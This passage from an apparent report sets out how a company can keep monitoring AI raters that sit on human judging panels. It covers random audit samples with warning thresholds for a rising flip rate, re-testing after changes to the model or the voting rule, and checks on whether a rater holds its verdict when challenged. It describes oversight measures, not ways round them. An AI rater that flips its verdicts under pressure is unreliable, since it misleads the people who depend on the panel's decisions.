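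After launch, the company should keep sending a random sample of cases to a human panel as well. Suppose the flip rate was 2% in testing, and the company treats 16 or more flips in a sample of 500 as a warning. If the rate has doubled to 4%, the sample has about an 85% chance of triggering the warning. If the rate is still 2%, the chance of a false warning is about 5%.

The company should go back to recording the AI's ratings without counting them whenever it changes the model, its instructions, the voting rule or the number of AI seats. Rerunning a fixed set of old cases every week would also reveal changes the vendor made without notice. It wouldn't reveal a change in the mix of cases, such as a sudden increase in medical questions, so the company still needs the random sample of new cases. Some of the old cases should test whether the rater keeps its verdict when challenged, since *Jagged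 Judges* (2026) reports that accuracy on labelled data is a poor guide to this.

The evidence supports some parts of this plan better than others. The effect of a second seat follows from the voting rule alone. Experiments support testing models together and under shared messages, although most used benchmark questions rather than working panels. The order of the stages, the sample sizes and the two limits are matters of judgement that should depend on how much harm a wrong decision can do. A company that sorts restaurant reviews could reasonably skip the randomised stage, but one that screens answers about poisons or medicines should not.
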